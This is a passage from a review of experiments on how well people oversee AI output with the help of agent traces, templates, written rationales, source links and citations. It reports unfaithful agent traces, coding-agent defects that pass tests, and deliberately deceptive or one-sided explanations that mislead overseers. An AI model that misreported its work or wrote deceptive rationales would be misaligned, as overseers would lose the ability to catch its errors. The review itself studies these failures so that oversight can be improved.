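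These experiments used images, and reading an explanation is a different task. *EduPanel* (2026) is closer to AI oversight. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of their judgements concerned ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught a far smaller share of errors than participants in the two reasoning experiments did, but the lower share of ratings with errors may not be the reason, because teaching quality is also harder to judge than arithmetic.

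### Checking what an agent did

A maths solution contains everything the reader needs to check it, but a web-browsing agent may take dozens of actions, and the evidence for its answer is spread across the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such an agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, produces a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and screenshots with summaries in between. It also asks for approval before irreversible actions, but the second and third studies covered only checks made after it had finished.

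In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 at working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

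The pizza error is a good example of an unfaithful trace. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the order, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Rearranging the log would not have revealed the error, so the participant had to compare the log with the order itself.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each completed requirement. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification.

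These percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, and each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking may reflect the tasks. Participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An overview of sensible steps can hide that the agent carried one out badly.

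In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added an improved specification to the full trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and the ordinary trace, each for two correct and two wrong answers.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
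| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The redesign's small rise in accuracy came only from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. Participants also seemed to catch errors faster with the redesign, although the interval for that difference includes zero.

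The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an overseer who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero, so the experiment needs repeating with more people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the rise.

The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even if the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement. As with a form filled in by a model, the tidy layout did not mean that anyone had checked the contents. A tick would deserve more trust if ordinary code added it after comparing the order with the request.

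### Defects that pass the tests

Even a tick from a real test can mislead people if the test covers too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the compulsory tests. In two others, the tests failed and a message revealed the problem. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

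In one task, the code had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero. Participants fixed this defect in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed the defect. Across all six versions, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

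Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without passing through all these stages. The most common failure was checking only things that were irrelevant to the defect. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, neither of which could expose the defect. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

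Participants rarely realized that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 attempts with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of a missed defect than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the research on rare targets. If so, overseers may be less alert when an agent is usually right, because they see long runs of correct work.

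Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare explanation formats, but their results suggest what a useful explanation would contain. "All tests passed" was true of the gym code, but the participant could not learn anything about refunds from it. A template filled in by a program could list each requirement beside the tests that cover it and print "not tested" next to refunds. That would direct people to a relevant check, the step where most of the unsuccessful attempts went wrong. Somebody would first have to write the list of requirements and link it correctly to the tests, and the template would omit any requirement they forgot.

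### Why the two reasoning experiments disagree

The experiments by Zhou and Lim differ in much more than their results:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between formats | The display of the same steps | The model's reasoning |
| Localization with plain text | 66.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong solutions | 90% | About half |
| Types of planted error | Nine | Two |
| What each person checked | Ten problems in one format | One problem in six formats |

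The first row gives the most likely explanation. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and made each one easier to compare with the original problem, which reduces the effort of checking. Lim and colleagues' structured formats added a plan, further questions or a general outline, so the reader had more material to work through and more places where the error might be. The two results are compatible if structure helps when it brings a claim closer to its evidence but hinders when it adds more claims.

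How hard it was to find errors in the plain text may also have mattered. Zhou's students often missed the faulty step in it, so other formats had room to do better. Lim's participants almost always found it (21 of 22), so no format could have improved much on plain text. The types of error may explain part of this difference. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps, which are hard to point to, while Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises.

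Lim's participants also saw the same problem six times. Anyone who had already read a correct solution could recognize a wrong answer in the next format without checking the reasoning. That may be why people noticed nearly all the errors in every format. Remembering a correct solution would have helped them less in finding the faulty step when two formats divided the solution differently.

The high error rates explain the conflict less well. They affected every format within an experiment, so they would reverse a ranking of formats only if some formats made people more suspicious than others. They matter more for estimating how many errors an overseer would catch at work.

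Interactivity could also explain part of Zhou's result, since the students could replay the steps and Lim's participants couldn't. An experiment could separate the effect of interactivity from that of structure by including a version with the same summary and colours but no controls. Neither experiment did this, and neither tested a program-filled template. A loan template that printed the income next to the figure on the applicant's payslip would partly resemble Zhou's displays, while one that began with a paragraph on how the bank generally assesses applicants would be closer to Lim's.

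## Experiments that add a written rationale to an AI recommendation

The experiments below test free-form rationales written by a language model, and none includes a template. Most compare an AI's recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus a rationale. The others compare rationales with source evidence, such as passages from the document the AI had read. These experiments can show whether a free-form rationale helps an overseer, but a template with the same content might have helped or harmed just as much.

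### More agreement without better decisions

MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose, screens its applications before it looks closely at the best ones. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this screening, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. The experiment had three conditions: no AI, a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a recommendation with reasons.

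Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendations than screeners without it, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions. Screeners who could read the AI's written reasons followed it more than those who saw only "pass" or "fail", but their decisions were no better. There were also signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

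In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft of the study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that the extra agreement arose on MIT Solve's subjective criteria. On these, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and this was as true of the 72 experts as of the other screeners. The reasons made no significant difference on the objective criteria, which a screener can settle with facts. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A screener can look up a fact in the application with or without the AI's reasons, but she can't look up whether an idea is promising, so she may be persuaded by a confident explanation.

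The draft also includes mouse-tracking data. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, people who clicked around its advice more were more likely to override it, particularly if they were shown its reasons. Lane and colleagues take this as a sign of closer scrutiny. It could equally mean that people who already disagreed with the AI were looking for reasons to override it.

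An early-stage idea has no correct verdict, so any measure of decision quality is partly a matter of opinion. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by using cases with known outcomes. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw a rationale written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

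Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and only the neutral rationale clearly raised agreement with the AI compared with the bare prediction (p = 0.03). These results did not support the researchers' prediction, made before collecting data, that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more and answer less accurately. The extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. It also slowed them down, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen.

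In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the AI was wrong. That would explain why accuracy stayed flat even though people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Participants were told after every decision whether they had been correct, which gave them some chance to learn when to distrust the AI, but the rationales still seemed to impair their judgement. The result for the neutral text matters most for a bank choosing a format, because telling a language model to avoid persuasive language would not have prevented the effect.

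### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave AI advice to lay people and doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, and gives the same main figures for lay people.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed an ordinary mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI's verdict was right on 10 of the 12. All participants saw the verdict and the AI's confidence in it. Some saw nothing more, and others also saw a heatmap of the image regions that led to the verdict, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows how many percentage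 points each kind of help added to people's accuracy.

| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI's advice was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the bare verdict was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.035). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

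Prose does better in the last column only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare verdict, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, prose would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But the average treats all mistakes alike, and a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Prose did worst in the middle column, which matters most for an overseer whose job is to stop the AI's errors.

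The explanations more often described an ambiguous feature as if it clearly fitted the AI's diagnosis than included an invented symptom, which was rare. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a lay reader could see some of it in the photograph, but had no way of knowing how much should cause concern.

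Lay people also seemed poor at judging the quality of written explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, the advantage of prose over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among those the dermatologists considered poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

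In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, drawn from a pool of 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare verdict raised this by about 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats. The difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

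Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, because a doctor can test an explanation against what she already knows. But their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 images. If the physicians were right on 11.5% of those, the 153 of them had only about 44 correct answers to lose, or 11 for each format. Their accuracy also would not have changed when a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

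A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that experience helps. More of the students than the physicians were fully deferential, meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. Written explanations also had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence then matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

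Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before making any judgement of their own. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's verdict first. That figure is very uncertain because each combination of order and format had only about 19 physicians. It still deserves attention because overseers often see the AI's output before forming their own view.

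### A clear benefit on law-school questions

The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had a very different result. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten difficult reasoning questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups also saw a rationale by the same model, a rationale by a human expert, or the model's probability for each option.

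| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's rationale | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

"Recovered" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the correct one. Students with the model's rationales were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, and their accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so their gain over the bare answer breaks down as

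> 0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8 = 24 points

Two thirds of the gain came from students accepting more good advice, and one third from their rejecting more bad advice. In the skin experiment, lay people accepted more good advice but also more bad advice. The students improved on both, so the rationales made them better at telling good advice from bad as well as more willing to follow the AI.

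The evidence for better recovery is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. Recovery was 38 of 80 judgements against 22 of 80, but these all concerned the same four wrong answers, and four other mistakes might have come with more convincing rationales. The paper also reports the same test result (H = 22.30) for both accuracy and recovery, probably by mistake, and it gives follow-up comparisons between groups only for accuracy. No group worked without AI, so nobody knows how many questions the students could have answered alone. Marusich and colleagues cite another LSAT experiment in which the AI was wrong half the time and people using it scored 4% lower than the AI alone.

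Even so, this is the best result for free text in any of these experiments. The presence of prose alone can't explain it, because the experts' rationales were also prose and helped much less.

### What makes a rationale checkable

The same researchers also tried visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. Among 100 students, those without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles and those with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a rationale, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students with written rationales recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The overall difference in recovery narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and two different AI models supplied the advice, so the rationales may not explain the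 low rate.

A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in prose or as a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

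One reason the researchers suggest is that an LSAT question and its rationale are both in words, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words into shapes before she can check them. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it. Suppose the premises are that every branch manager has a law degree and that Ruth has one, and the AI concludes that Ruth must be a branch manager. A student who sees only the conclusion has to work through the problem herself. If the rationale reads "All managers have law degrees, and Ruth has one," she can see the faulty step and may notice that people who aren't managers can have law degrees too.

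The other tasks lacked at least one of these conditions. Lay people had the photograph of the mole but didn't know how to read it. People predicting a student's result could check every fact in the rationale against the table, but true facts about study time and absences don't show whether the student passed. Screeners applying MIT Solve's subjective criteria could check the rationale only against their own opinion.

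By this reasoning, a useful rationale makes claims that the reader can check against something in front of her, that she knows how to judge, and that would settle the matter if true. For example, she can check "The loan is 35% of the income on the applicant's March payslip" against the payslip, but "The loan is large for this income" gives her no figure to check. Either a template or a language model could write the more specific sentence.

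This account was devised after the results were known, and it doesn't fit every finding. Zhu and colleagues showed 19 students maths justifications that could be checked in the same way as an LSAT rationale, but the students judged answers slightly less accurately with them. Those students were already right more than 80% of the time without help, so they had less to gain than people facing hard LSAT questions.

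### Contradictions and links to sources

If rationales help when people can check them, adding sources should help too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately and together. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant that got half of them right. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

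| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

In the first column, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The researchers also didn't ask people for their own answer before showing them Theta's, so the table doesn't distinguish people whom Theta misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

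Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs. When people had both, their agreement with wrong answers was close to what it had been with neither.

People opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had one. Some who did found that the source contradicted Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta for this reason. The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Links to unreliable pages, or to pages that nobody opens, could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

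When Theta explained its answer, people again rated its justification almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people less curious. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about roughly 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but only about 28% of those that came with an explanation. An officer who would have questioned an unexplained refusal might accept the same refusal if it came with a paragraph of explanation.

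Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People relied on these three answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. Three questions are very few, and Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in the text rather than planting them, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

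If the effect is real, developers have a reason to be careful about polishing explanations. A second language model that removed the contradiction but kept the wrong answer would remove the reader's only clue to the error. A template that printed both populations and used code to compute the percentage would make the clue harder to miss, but its designer would have to know in advance that the question was about a ratio.

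### Source passages instead of an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared showing people an explanation with showing them the evidence. Their 162 participants checked facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the extracted answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second group saw three paragraphs that a standard search program had picked because they shared the most distinctive words with the answer. The third group saw a language model's explanation but could not open the article.

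| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow approximately from the two above them. If w is the share of wrong answers that people caught, then

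> accuracy − acceptance = 0.6w − 0.3

For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives a w of about 0.40. Irons and colleagues confirmed with their own test that this group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and speed would have chosen the explanations. The gap in acceptance came mainly from answers that were lists or summaries, and was much smaller for short facts such as a location.

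The instructions probably made the explanations more convincing. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong. The model still explained the error in some of the wrong answers, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants therefore mistook a one-sided argument for an independent check. A model asked to check the answers might have done much better, and Irons and colleagues suggest trying explanations that argue both sides.

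The three paragraphs resemble a program-filled template in that ordinary code selected and copied the words and could not invent any. But the experiment didn't compare templates with free text, because the two groups saw different information and only one saw an argument for accepting the answer. It does show that a quick, mechanical extract can keep most of the value of a full document. The extract's weakness was a higher rate of false alarms, perhaps because people rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it.

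*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that appeared on the same screen as evidence. In the study, 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

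| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows are not significant. With the evidence one click away, the explanations didn't measurably increase overreliance, though an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Participants said an explanation helped when it didn't match the evidence, because the mismatch exposed a flaw in the AI's reasoning.

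The last row is less reassuring because it shows that people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. That did no visible harm in this experiment, perhaps because most people still read at least one document. But an officer with a hundred files might stop opening the evidence altogether, which would put her in the same position as Irons and colleagues' explanation group, who caught 40% of the errors.

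Where the evidence appears may matter as much as whether it exists. Kim's participants had to follow links to see it and seldom did, while all but three of Warren's 208 participants opened at least one document when they could do so in place. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Still, a loan officer is surely more likely to read a payment record on the same screen than one in another system.

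### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Reading the evidence does not always keep people from relying on wrong AI answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether each cited source supported it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

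Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help turned 110 wrong answers into right ones and 23 right answers into wrong ones. Correct switching (RAIR) and correct resistance (RSR) were both about 64%, but they depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the citations:

| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
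| Correct resistance (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer nearly always kept it if no citation seemed to support the AI. If a citation did seem to support it, 15 of 23 switched to a wrong answer.

These figures don't prove that the citations caused the change. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had supporting citations, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported each answer. A physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The wrong answers with supporting citations may also have been more plausible than the others. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show whether resistance would have been higher without them.

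It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to support, because it did predict whether the AI was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the AI was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting citation | 143 | 11 |
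| No supporting citation | 25 | 13 |

An overseer who rejected every answer without a supporting citation would have caught 13 of the 24 errors and wrongly rejected 25 of the 168 correct answers. This filter is useful, but it would have missed the other 11 errors, and an overseer who trusts it has less reason to check those answers again.

The physicians also judged that only 60.6% of the citations supported the answer they accompanied. A reader would therefore learn little about how well supported an answer is from a line reading "Sources: 3", whether a program or a language model wrote that line. Code can confirm that a quotation matches its source word for word, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the passage supports the conclusion. If the missed payments belong to another customer, a template would still quote the record exactly, and an officer who checked the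 quotation but not the name would become more confident in the wrong refusal.

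## Experiments with misleading explanations

In most of the experiments so far, explanations misled people because the AI had made a mistake and the explanation supported it. An explanation can also mislead because its designer wants it to, or because a company trained its model to write text that people approve of. Templates and free text allow these last two in different ways.

### What each format prevents

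Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on applicants' postcodes, and the bank doesn't want its loan officers to notice. A language model writing free text could praise the officer's judgement, dwell on the missed payments and never mention the postcode. A program-filled template can't adapt its tone or emphasis, because the code prints the same sentences for every applicant. But its designer can still leave out the line about postcodes, or include them in a vague field such as "Other factors". The template will also copy any errors in the bank's records.

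| Can the explanation mislead through... | Program-filled template | Model-filled form | Free-form explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery or an overconfident tone? | Only if the designer wrote it in | Yes, inside each field | Yes |
| Emphasis that shifts from case to case? | Only by a fixed rule | Yes, inside each field | Yes |
| Omitted facts? | Yes, if no field covers them | Yes | Yes |
| Badly chosen fields? | Yes | Yes | It has no fields, but the model can choose its topics badly |
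| False entries? | Yes, if the data or the method is wrong | Yes, and the model can invent them | Yes, and the model can invent them |

When a language model fills in a form, a heading such as "Factors the officer should question" makes it write something on the subject, even if only "None". The form can therefore contain both the designer's mistakes in choosing the fields and the model's mistakes in filling them.

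An auditor could still catch the missing postcode by comparing the template's fields with the model's inputs, but free text has no fixed fields to compare.

### Arguing one side or both

The loan officers Ana and Tom show how false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts, differs from overreliance. Ana accepted 17 of the AI's recommendations, of which 6 were wrong, so her false trust is 6 ÷ 17 = 35%. Tom accepted 13, of which 4 were wrong, so his is 4 ÷ 13 = 31%. These rates are similar, although Ana accepted 75% of the AI's errors and Tom only 50%. False trust measures how reliable the recommendations an officer accepts are, so a person can lower it by accepting more correct answers without catching any more errors.

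In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Vardhan Palod and colleagues measured false trust using maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

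Participants were in five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace of the model that produced it, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw arguments for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
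|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper states that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly raised false trust, but its figures show the highest rate among people who saw only the answer. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but also many more correct ones, which lowered the rate of false trust.

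People accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided explanations. If the same rates held for 1,000 outputs of which 50 were wrong, an overseer would catch about 27 errors with two-sided explanations and 21 with one-sided ones. But two-sided explanations would also lead the overseer to reject about 60 more correct outputs (307 compared with 247).

The evidence for this benefit is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided text would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two-sided text was also no better than the raw reasoning trace at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In both groups, people accepted correct answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but those shown the two-sided text accepted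 fewer answers overall.

The two explanations differed in format as well as content. The one-sided explanation was a single passage of up to 250 words. For the two-sided explanation, the model filled in a form with two fixed headings, writing up to 250 words under each, so it could be twice as long. The opposing argument seems more likely than the headings to have caused the extra caution, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

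A model that must argue against every answer will also object to correct ones. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes somebody could have made, such as mishandling a substitution, without identifying any in the actual solution. Such objections could make people doubt what they already know. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance.

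People's ratings were a poor guide here too. The model that wrote the one-sided explanation had played no part in reaching the answer, but in 83.0% of cases people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For the reasoning trace, the figure was 56.5%.

### False labels and false reasons

In the exam experiment, the explanations of wrong answers supported a model's own errors. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) instead studied deliberately deceptive explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They analysed the ratings of 589 people in the United States, who judged 20 true and false news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave feedback and the person could revise the rating.

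Some people saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Everyone received honest feedback on some headlines and deceptive feedback on others, and learned about the deception only at the end.

| Effect of deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
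| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Total | +1.03 | −2.44 |

Explanations made the deception more effective, but the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect on both kinds of headline. A bare label is the simplest template. It has one field and no room for tone, flattery or selective emphasis, yet a false entry in that field shifted people's beliefs considerably. On these figures, removing the prose would remove less than a third of the harm.

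Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They did not preregister this comparison. The deceptive and honest texts did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features probably don't explain the result.

A simpler explanation is that deceptive feedback could move ratings further. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move only one point closer to the truth, but three points away from it. If people's initial ratings tended toward the truth, deceptive feedback would produce larger changes even if its reasons were no more convincing. The result doesn't show that a false explanation is inherently more persuasive than a true one.

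Danry and colleagues counted an explanation as logically valid if it would prove the label, assuming its claims were true. People believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the deceptive explanation supporting them was logically invalid, but invalid logic made no significant difference for true headlines. Similarly, contradictions in Theta's answers seemed to make people more doubtful. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, so overseers can't rely on finding them.

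People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. But people rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable, which would be another case of the illusion of explanatory depth.

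### Structure can mislead too

Researchers knew before the rise of language models that a tidy, rule-like explanation could deceive people. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed through a user study that misleading explanations could manipulate how much experts in the relevant field trusted a black-box model, meaning one whose workings the user can't inspect.

They pointed out that an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still hide its biases. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else. Of 100 applicants from that district, 90 have missed payments, compared with 10 of 100 applicants from elsewhere. The rule "The model refuses people with missed payments" gives the right prediction for 90 applicants in each group, or 180 of 200. A template could truthfully print "This rule matches 90% of the model's decisions",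 and an officer might never suspect that the model used only the district. The officer would learn more from the exceptions, because the 10 refused applicants with clean records, all from that district, would reveal the bias.

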